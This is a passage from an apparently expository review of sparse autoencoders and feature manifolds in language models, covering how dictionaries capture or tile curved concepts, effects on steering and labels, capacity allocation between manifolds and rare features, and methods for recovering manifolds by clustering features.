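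Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on such a circle and saw this happen, with atoms closer together in larger dictionaries. When they also let the distance from the centre vary, extra atoms stopped helping beyond about two per dimension, probably one for each sign, as in the $\pm e_1$, $\pm e_2$ arrangement. They consider varying distances more realistic, since a concept can be present more or less strongly.

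### A theorem about an ideal decoder

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is guaranteed under certain conditions. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary, so that a small $\mu$ means all atoms are nearly perpendicular. For a manifold with embedding dimension $k$, the theorem requires that:

- some group of exactly $k$ atoms spans the same flat space as the manifold;
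- $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, which is 0.33 for a circle and 0.2 for a helix;
- the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\lambda$.

An idealised sparse decoder using the same dictionary then captures the manifold, with an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$.

"Decoder" here means orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure for finding the code, which in an SAE is the encoder's job. It picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the activation, finds the best coefficients for all atoms picked so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the activation, and repeats the search on what remains. The condition on $\mu$ ensures that, for a point in the group's flat space, the search always picks an atom from the group.

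A trained encoder has no such guarantee. Suppose the manifold is a line segment along (1, 0), so $k$ = 1, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The largest absolute similarity between atoms is 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, and the other two conditions also hold. An encoder could still reconstruct the point (1.2, 0) exactly by giving the last two atoms a strength of 1 and the first a strength of 0, so that neither atom it uses captures the segment alone. Matching pursuit would choose (1, 0) first, because its dot product with the point is 1.2 and the others' are 0.72.

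A sparsity penalty discourages that code, which uses two atoms where one would do. But an SAE's one-pass (amortised) encoder has a more basic limit. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can recover every sparse code when the activation has fewer dimensions than the dictionary has atoms. This is a worst-case result, so such an encoder may still do well on typical data.

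In the circle example, suppose a second concept's atom has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with $e_1$. When that concept is present at strength 1, it adds 0.2 to the dot product with $e_1$. A ReLU encoder can cancel this with a bias of −0.2, but the feature then misses points on the circle where $\cos\theta$ is below 0.2. Matching pursuit can avoid missing these points by subtracting the second concept's contribution first.

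More expressive encoders recover codes better, according to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), but a better encoder cannot make up for a poor dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and replaced their encoders with a solver that optimised the code for each input. This still performed worse than a method that used the same kind of solver but learned its own dictionary. The theorem assumes that a suitable group of atoms exists, and training may not produce one.

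The condition on $\mu$ is also hard to combine with non-negative strengths. Opposite atoms have an absolute cosine similarity of 1. Three evenly spaced atoms have 0.5, the lowest possible for three atoms in a plane, which still exceeds the limit of 0.33 for a circle. With non-negative strengths, an SAE needs at least three atoms to cover a centred circle using atoms in its plane, so it violates the condition. The proof avoids this conflict by allowing coefficients of either sign.

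Published dictionaries do not meet the condition either. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, although in the SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. The theorem also treats one manifold at a time. Applied to a whole activation with 64 active atoms, the condition would require $\mu$ below 0.008, which is impossible because any 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions include a pair with an absolute similarity of at least 0.015. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE that violates it might still capture some manifolds, but this has to be tested empirically.

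### A test on eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data. They used circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, with six versions of each, making 48 manifolds. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size, so that an SAE would not neglect the small ones, and placed each in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each data vector was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these vectors, setting the number of active atoms to nine values from 3 to 25.

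To measure capture, they selected atoms for each manifold one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. They then kept only those atoms' strengths in the SAE's codes and calculated the fraction of the manifold's variance that the atoms reconstructed. If this fraction is near 1 with $k$ atoms, those atoms capture the manifold.

The score peaked when about four atoms were active. Unrelated manifolds shared the same atoms when fewer were active, while with many more, redundant atoms fired at each point and each became less specific (dilution). Sparsity can therefore change how a dictionary of the same size represents the same shapes.

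The location of the peak is puzzling. The eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so the four manifolds in a data vector span about 10.5 dimensions. An SAE with four active atoms has only one for each manifold, too few to specify a position on most of them. Bhalla and colleagues also examined which atoms fired together and found the clearest grouping by manifold at about 8 to 16 active atoms, which is closer to the 10.5 dimensions. The 48 manifolds need only 126 dimensions in total and 128 are available, so this is not superposition by the paper's own definition, although the randomly placed flat spaces do overlap.

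The score can also fail to detect a circle that an SAE has captured with opposite atoms. If the four atoms are $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$, the selection procedure picks one from each opposite pair. The directions of these two atoms account for all the variance, so the procedure has no basis for selecting the other two. But each chosen atom fires on only half of the circle, so together they reconstruct only 50% of the variance. An SAE with a perfect four-atom solution could therefore score 0.5 and appear not to have captured the circle.

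### What happens in Llama 3.1 8B

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on the model's layer-19 activations for 500 million tokens of The Pile. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and most SAEs had 64, 128 or 256 active features. For the main analysis, they kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, which were 16 of the 25 listed configurations.

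The concepts included the four whose curved or straight shapes PCA had shown (days, temperatures, ages and colours), as well as years, places, formality, sentence length and political bias. For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues again selected atoms one at a time and measured how much variance the selected atoms explained. The explained variance rose as they added atoms and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that no small group of atoms spans the manifold and that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

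The result is an average over manifolds and designs, so some SAEs may have come closer to capture than others. The selection procedure has the same trouble with opposite atoms here. The exact contribution of each manifold is also known for the artificial data but not for Llama's activations. The weekday prompts, for example, also vary the time of day, and an SAE may use extra atoms to represent that. These problems could exaggerate the number of atoms a manifold needs, but they would not by themselves make features fire on separate stretches of the manifold.

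A comparison of SAE designs suggests that their dictionaries are more alike in how they represent manifolds than in their individual atoms. Bhalla and colleagues paired up the features of different SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two sets. The atoms matched poorly, and so did the features' activity on random text, but activity on points from a single manifold matched well. This partly supports the idea that different dictionaries can describe the same manifold equally well. The evidence is weaker than a comparison across random starts followed by steering would be, because the SAEs were all reconstructing the same points and a match in activity doesn't show how the model uses them.

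### Tuning curves for years and days

A tuning curve plots how strongly a unit responds as one quantity changes. Neuroscientists use such curves for cells that respond to a particular edge angle or place in a room. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for the ten features most relevant to years in each SAE. The features' activations rose and fell smoothly, and their ranges overlapped. In most of the SAEs, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

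A feature for years ending in 7 fires at many separate places along the curve, so the periodic features don't fit the simplest picture of tiling. Ten features for the last digit and twenty for the decade can distinguish 200 years, whereas one feature per year would require 200 features. Tokenisation may partly explain the periodic features. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the experiment recorded the activation at the last token. A feature that responds to the token "7" would produce the same ten-year pattern without representing a position on a helix.

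For the circle of days, the researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space containing it, ran each point through the SAE and coloured it by its strongest feature. Different features were strongest near different days. The boundaries between their regions depended on the SAE's design: TopK features divided the space by angle, and L1 features divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of the designs predicts.

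These maps are weak evidence for tiling, because colouring by the strongest feature produces separate patches even under capture. The four atoms $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$ would appear as four quarters of the circle, although each fires on half of it. Weekdays are also an awkward test case, because Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters with little between them. A dictionary of seven separate concepts would contain one feature per day whether or not a continuous ring connects the days.

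Colour and temperature are more informative because their values vary continuously. Features for colour had mixed tuning curves across hue, and features for temperature covered different parts of the range. Fel and colleagues describe a clearer case of tiling in the vision model InceptionV1, where each SAE atom responded to a narrow range of curve orientations and the atoms together covered the full 360 degrees. A single group of atoms with signed strengths covered all the orientations, which suggests that the SAE, not the network, had split them up.

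### Does the geometry explain weak steering?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry explains several disappointing results with SAEs, including the weak or erratic effects of steering with one feature. If an atom represents only part of a curve, adding more of it should push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

For example, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), and each day has its own atom. Wednesday's atom is (−0.22, 0.97). Adding it to Monday's activation at strength 1 gives (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly towards Tuesday but is 25% farther from the centre than any real day. At strength 5, the activation is still 12 degrees short of Wednesday and almost five times as far from the centre as it should be. Setting Monday's feature to zero and Wednesday's to 1 gives Wednesday's activation exactly, but that edit changes two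 features.

Bhalla and colleagues steer between the centres of groups of activations, so they do not test this with single SAE features. The best causal evidence comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who also steered between such centres. They measured how far the model's output distributions were from those it produces naturally, summed along the path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 along the fitted curve and 0.93 along a straight line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Averaged over four concepts, the straight-line total was 2.8 times the curved one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a task where the model infers a distribution of numbers. Straight-line steering produced predictions unlike any of the target distributions.

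Both studies show that straight paths can cause problems on a curved manifold. But moving in a straight line between two centres is already a better-informed intervention than adding a single atom, because it removes the old value as well as adding the new one. The studies also chose concepts with a known order or shape, whereas most steering experiments try to add a topic or change a behaviour. Failures in those experiments may have a simpler cause than curvature.

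Researchers may instead have chosen the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features whose top predicted words match the text that activates them from those whose top predicted words match their effect on the model's output. Only a high score for matching effects predicted good steering. Features that looked relevant because of the text that activated them were often ineffective.

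Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested a better way to select SAE features on AxBench, a benchmark where an earlier study had found that simple baselines steered better than SAEs. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only features whose atoms affected the output. They also tuned the strength for each feature, whereas the earlier study had used one strength for all. Single features then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still worked better. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best-matched pairs of features and labels, the result shows only that some single features steer well. That still challenges any claim that steering with one direction is bound to fail.

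Evidence on whether crowded atoms are harder to steer with is mixed. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with close neighbours needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model. The geometric account might lead one to expect the opposite on a tiled manifold, where atoms should be close together. The researchers suggest that adding one atom also adds some of its neighbours' directions, which helps if the neighbours promote the same behaviour.

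This doesn't refute the geometric account, because Khan and colleagues measured how easily a feature caused refusals and left the study of side effects for later work. Steering could push an activation off the manifold and still produce a refusal. The researchers also discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 because the text had broken down. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that combining similar features improved steering. This would be expected if a concept is spread over several atoms, but also if each atom is a noisy estimate of the same straight direction.

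Later layers add another complication. Hoang and colleagues note that when a feature's effects span several output directions, steering with it can also change the probabilities of related answers. This can happen even if the concept lies on a straight line. The geometric explanation for weak steering is therefore plausible for graded or cyclic concepts, but unproven in general. To distinguish it from poor feature selection, researchers would need to steer with single features on and off known manifolds, matching the two sets for their effect on the output.

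### Labels that are right but incomplete

The same argument applies to written descriptions of features. Bhalla and colleagues claim that examining atoms one at a time will recover no meaning or suggest a false one. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, makes the milder claim that each label may be accurate for its own part of the manifold but leave out the overall structure. In its example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and another about extreme heat fires at the other.

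The example supports the milder claim. Both labels are true and informative, but they omit that the two features belong to one ordered scale. A researcher who sees that the cold-weather feature is inactive can't tell a mild day from a hot one, and might not think to look for the features that would distinguish them. The label "years ending in 7" has the same limitation.

Neither source measures how often labels mislead. A direct test would compare description scores for features on known manifolds with scores for similar features elsewhere. Jørgensen and Hansen provide some evidence against the stronger claim. Features they labelled from tagged posts often made the model write about the tagged subject, even when they selected those features without looking at their effect on the output. However, those labels were for topics, and a topic such as baseball may not lie on a curve.

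## How a dictionary divides its capacity between manifolds and rare features

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, so every feature that tiles a common manifold can't represent a rarer concept. Michaud and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a model that Ari Brill developed in 2024 to explain how neural networks improve with size.

### The allocation model

Suppose concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations and has $n_i$ of the SAE's $N$ features. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the lowest average loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) that $n_i$ features can achieve on that concept. The expected loss is then

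$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

and training an SAE amounts to choosing the $n_i$.

The losses add up like this only if each feature fires for a single concept, its atom lies in the flat space containing that concept, and the flat spaces of different concepts are at right angles. Absorption breaks the first condition and superposition breaks the last. Michaud and colleagues accept these conditions as simplifications and also assume that training finds the best allocation.

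The simplest case has only discrete concepts, which are either absent or present at strength 1. A concept with no feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. With one feature, the SAE reconstructs the concept perfectly and it adds only the penalty $\lambda$. Further features don't help. A feature for concept $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most common concepts. If $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that more features could remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times as many features reduce it tenfold.

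On a manifold, extra features can keep helping. Michaud and colleagues model this with $L_i = n_i^{-\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly and never levels off. In the best allocation, one more feature must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

When $\beta > \alpha$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta < \alpha$, the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges, so the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it becomes. The number of concepts found then grows only as

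$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.25, the exponent is 5/6.

| Features | Concepts found, up to a constant | Concepts per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 0.22 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 4.6 million | 0.05 |

A dictionary with a million features covers about 26,000 concepts if the rarest of them gets exactly one feature. A fifth of the features go to the most common concept.

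In this second regime, the loss also falls as a smooth power law, $N^{-\beta}$. The steady improvement that Gao and colleagues measured fits either regime, so it doesn't show that wider dictionaries keep capturing new concepts at the same rate.

A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues solved the allocation numerically for a case where the most common concept is a manifold, all the others are discrete, and $\alpha$ = 0.5. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features went to the manifold. The three-millionth concept is about five billion times rarer than the manifold, so even a tiny improvement in reconstructing the manifold reduces the loss more than learning that concept would.

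### Whether manifolds keep absorbing features

The simulation assumes a small $\beta$. To see what $\beta$ might be, Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre. On the higher-dimensional spheres the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, with $\beta$ around 0.05.

Extra features stop helping at about two per dimension when the distance from the centre varies (here from 0.5 to 2). The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs. Michaud and colleagues think this levelling off is probably the strongest argument against the bad regime.

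The plateau may be due more to the encoder than to the manifold. A threshold on a dot product picks out a narrow arc only if all the points are the same distance from the origin. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature fires within 26 degrees of its atom at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5. A perfect encoder could still lower the L1 penalty by using more closely spaced atoms at every radius. TopK ranks features against each other, so (biases aside) scaling up an activation doesn't change which features fire. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK, and their reply may not apply to it.

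Theory partly supports this worry. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why, with an L1 penalty and no limit on width, one optimal dictionary has a separate atom for every data point. As in absorption, activating a single combined atom incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Splitting stops early when the data lie on a few rays. For example, a dictionary with 30 features, trained on points forming a cross, needed only four. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that splitting is unavoidable if the error must be low and the concept has more dimensions than the number of features allowed to fire together.

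A stronger sparsity penalty can sometimes stop the growth. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the number of features that SAEs found in small networks trained on parity problems levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 weight was at least 0.1, but kept rising at 0.01. Parity problems involve discrete bits, though, so this is closer to the model's easy case than to a manifold.

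### Evidence from trained dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues don't determine which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ by sorting Gemma Scope features by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the slope was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 features and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They convert this into an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which looks like a mistake, because the slope in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$. That would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the good regime. But tiling would also flatten the curve, by replacing one frequent feature with many rarer ones, so the slopes are poor evidence either way. A more speculative estimate, from how quickly language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

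Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly by computing each atom's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour, since features crowded onto a low-dimensional manifold should have atoms that nearly coincide. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Many of the live atoms that nearly coincided with dead ones fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold there before the surplus atoms died. In the vision model InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of atoms had a very close neighbour, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty hardly discourages.

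The shortage of near-identical atoms in Gemma is stronger evidence against dense tiling of circles and other simple curves than against tiling in general, because atoms that tile a higher-dimensional manifold need not be nearly identical. If ten thousand directions are scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of only about 0.94. Bhalla and colleagues also found that similarity between atoms did not show which features belonged to the same manifold in Llama 3.1 8B.

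Later measurements give mixed results. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs to measure how quickly error falls as SAE width increases, at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Error fell more slowly at layers where the activations were more curved and had a higher intrinsic dimension. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the 9B model. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial manifolds, intrinsic dimension mainly determined the rate of improvement, and curvature the error that remained at the largest width.

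In the allocation model, the rate at which loss falls is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A rate that follows geometry therefore suggests that $\beta$ is the smaller, which is the bad regime. This evidence is weak because Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of a whole layer's activations rather than the shapes of single concepts, and the amount of training varied with SAE width.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for the good regime in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and prove that wider dictionaries recover a growing set of the most common ones. The guarantee is weak, because for direction frequencies $p_i \propto i^{-1.5}$ it covers only about the cube root of the dictionary's size, or 100 directions for a dictionary of a million, up to a constant factor. Their simulations recovered far more.

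Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match (similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Common features were the most likely to persist, and the larger SAEs added a longer tail of narrow ones. This is what the discrete case predicts, but tiling could produce the same result, since different tilings of a circle usually match at that threshold too. The experiment also didn't use residual streams.

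*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) took features from an SAE with 65,536 features and inserted each into an SAE with 4,096. For BatchTopK, 73.8% of the inserted features improved the reconstruction, so they carried something the smaller SAE lacked. The figure was 33.8% for a design that trains features in a fixed order. But a feature that fills a gap in a coarse tiling of a manifold would also improve the reconstruction, so these features don't necessarily represent new concepts.

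At least one manifold in a production model takes up many features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along curved manifolds, and that families of sparse features divide these manifolds into segments. We can't infer from one example what share of a dictionary goes to manifolds overall.

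Rare concepts may also be missing because SAE training learns them slowly, since a feature that seldom fires gets few updates. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) rescale the updates so that rare and common features learn at the same local rate, and replace the one-pass encoder with an iterative one. On Gemma 2 2B, their features kept getting better at detecting concepts as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000, while ordinary SAEs largely levelled off. Because they changed both learning and inference, the gain can't be credited to the rescaling alone, but it suggests that some of the plateau in ordinary SAEs comes from how people train them rather than from manifolds.

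### Rare concepts and unfamiliar inputs

Even in the good regime, a dictionary leaves out everything rarer than its last concept. The omission matters more on unfamiliar text. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $q_i$ in the new text, the expected loss becomes

$$\sum_i q_i L_i(n_i),$$

but the $n_i$ still reflect the old frequencies $p_i$. Take a concept that occurs once in 100 million training tokens and once in 100 tokens of a specialised domain. Leaving it out costs a million times more in the domain than it did in training. The concept then ends up in the reconstruction error, or other features stand in for it badly. This would fit the finding of Suresh and colleagues that out-of-distribution inputs activate more features and often have a larger reconstruction error, though missing concepts are not the only possible cause.

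Widening the dictionary to capture rare features takes a lot of compute. Templeton and colleagues suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller things such as individual coffee shops. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) change the training data instead, which amounts to raising $p_i$ for the concepts of interest. They start with a small sample of text from a domain, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and continue training a general SAE on those passages. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of text. The resulting SAE for Gemma 2B covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than one trained further on the whole corpus.

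Muhamed and colleagues also tested generalisation from physics papers to physics questions and instructions. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by shared words, which did poorly on the questions and instructions. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, so a specialised SAE can overfit to the format of its examples.

A second change puts more weight on the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. In place of the average loss over $M$ inputs, training minimises

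$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{t\ell_j}\Big),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on input $j$. If nine inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.4. The formula gives 2.9 at $t$ = 1 and approaches 5 as $t$ grows. In a small test this lowered the worst errors and slightly raised the average one. It also produced broader features, which catch more rare concepts but give less precise control.

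The main practical test used short biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender to predict profession, and then removed SAE features linked to gender. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, these figures rose to 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender is not a rare concept, so the experiment is better evidence about how well SAEs cover a domain than about how well they capture rare concepts.

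Continued training may damage features that already work. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this by freezing the general SAE and training a second one on its reconstruction errors in the new domain, then adding the two outputs. Another approach sets target firing frequencies for groups of features, but it depends on choosing those frequencies well. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which this approach recovered every direction when given the right range of frequencies and 3.9% of them when given the wrong range. Specialised training also depends on prior knowledge, because someone has to supply text from the domain. It therefore can't add concepts for inputs that nobody expected.

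## Recovering whole manifolds from groups of features

When a dictionary spreads a manifold over many features, the features may still show the whole shape if someone can work out which of them belong together. Goodfire describes a pipeline for this that needs no labelled examples:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record which features fire on each one.
2. Measure how strongly each pair of features is related.
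3. Cluster the features that are strongly related.
4. Project the activations onto the space that each cluster's atoms span.
5. Plot the result and look for a shape, such as a ring.

Methods differ mainly in the second step, where they can compare the atoms' directions or the features' firing.

### Clustering atoms by direction

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered atoms by direction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In the simpler of their two methods, they linked any two atoms whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. Because sparsity favours tiling over capture, a large SAE is likely to have many atoms in the plane of a circle, with neighbours similar enough to link. The method relies on the SAE tiling or diluting the manifold, so it would miss a circle captured with two perpendicular atoms.

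For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's atoms alone and applied PCA. They then tested whether the two-dimensional point clouds could be split into simpler parts. A cloud is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its two coordinates are independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is also reducible if its parts never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own axis. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and no narrow straight band contains most of the points.

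The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in GPT-2 and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on a score that combined the two tests. Months ranked 105th when the tests were combined another way. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues had already picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye and could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. The days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, which agrees with the seven clusters Gupta and colleagues later reported. Seven such points are still irreducible, so the circle can be a two-dimensional feature without being a continuous ring.

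To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle. They moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

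They repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral, using the plane they had found from the SAE cluster at layer 8. The table gives the average score (logit) of the original answer minus that of the intended new answer, so a more negative number means a more successful edit.

| Where the layer-8 circle came from | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the weekday prompts | −2.58 | 0.029 |
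| Plane of the SAE cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The circle from PCA worked slightly better at its own layer but failed two layers earlier, where the SAE's plane still worked, possibly because the SAE learned from a broad range of text while the PCA version was fitted to 49 similar prompts. This is a single comparison in one model, and both versions used labels to place the days on the circle.

A model can also contain a circle that it can't use for these sums. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems. Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which Llama represents cyclic concepts on a circle but does the arithmetic by base-10 addition. This is compatible with the interventions, which show that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but not that the model adds days by rotating around it.

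### Clustering features by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is the wrong thing to compare. Atoms that capture a manifold together may be nearly perpendicular, and atoms that tile distant parts of it need not be similar either. They compare firing patterns instead, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature $i$ gets a value $s_i$ of 1 if it fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't, and the model assigns each pattern of firing a probability $p(s)$ such that

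$$\ln p(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \text{constant}.$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features depend on each other after accounting for all the others. Suppose features A and C both tend to fire with B but are otherwise unrelated. A and C will be correlated, but their coupling will be zero.

For two features on their own, the coupling has a simple formula:

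$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{11}n_{00}}{n_{10}n_{01}},$$

where $n_{11}$ counts the tokens on which both fire, $n_{00}$ those on which neither does, and the other two those on which only one does. If each feature fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, chance alone would make them coincide on 10.

| Tokens on which both fire | Coupling | Arrangement it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.29 | capture |
| 10 | 0 | unrelated |
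| 1 | −0.63 | tiling |

Under capture, the same few features fire whenever the concept is present, so their couplings are positive. Under tiling, one feature switches off as the next switches on, so their couplings are negative. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The clustering step uses the absolute value of $J$, so a strong coupling of either sign links two features. Finally, the researchers keep a cluster only if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its codes.

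The signs of the couplings are less clear when an SAE captures a circle with two pairs of opposite atoms. Opposite atoms never fire together, so two of the six couplings are negative. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by averaging the signs of its couplings, so this group could score at most (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, even though it captures the circle perfectly.

It takes many millions of tokens to tell mutual exclusion from chance when features are rare, because two unrelated features that each fire on one token in a thousand coincide on only about one token in a million. A dictionary of 32,768 features also has about 537 million pairs. The theory predicts well-defined clusters under capture or clean tiling, but not under dilution, which is how Bhalla and colleagues think real SAEs represent manifolds.

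### Five measures and nine features

To choose a measure of how features are related, Bhalla and colleagues took the three features most relevant to each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and computed five candidate measures for every pair. A good measure should give high values for pairs from the same manifold and low values for pairs from different manifolds.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
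|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | directions of the atoms | did not separate the manifolds |
| Pearson correlation | strengths of the features | did not separate the manifolds |
| Pointwise mutual information | joint firing relative to chance | not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one feature fires when the other does | among the two clearest |
| Ising coupling | direct dependence in firing | among the two clearest |

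Nine features give only nine pairs within a manifold and 27 between manifolds, which is little evidence for choosing a method to apply to 32,768 features. The Ising model also did no better than conditional co-activation, which is much easier to compute. Conditional co-activation is near zero both for features that exclude each other and for rare, unrelated ones, so its success suggests that the features overlapped, which fits dilution better than clean tiling.

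The comparison was also a harder test of cosine similarity than the clustering by Engels and colleagues. If 24 atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.97, so a chain of links can join all 24. If only three atoms are evenly spaced around it, each pair has a similarity of −0.5 and looks unrelated. The selection procedure makes such a spread likely, because after choosing one atom it picks the next to explain what the first does not. The result is therefore evidence against comparing isolated pairs by direction, but little evidence on whether linking a whole dictionary through its neighbours works.

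### The groups found in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising pipeline to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 19. The pipeline recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three concepts they had already studied with labelled data. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision there is in scientific text.

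The new group is better evidence than the three known ones that the pipeline can discover something, since nobody had chosen prompts to bring it out. But the researchers did not steer along it, so we don't know whether the model uses the shape. The three known groups show that the pipeline can find some real manifolds. They don't show how many of its other groups are spurious, or how many manifolds it misses, since there is no list of all the manifolds in the model.

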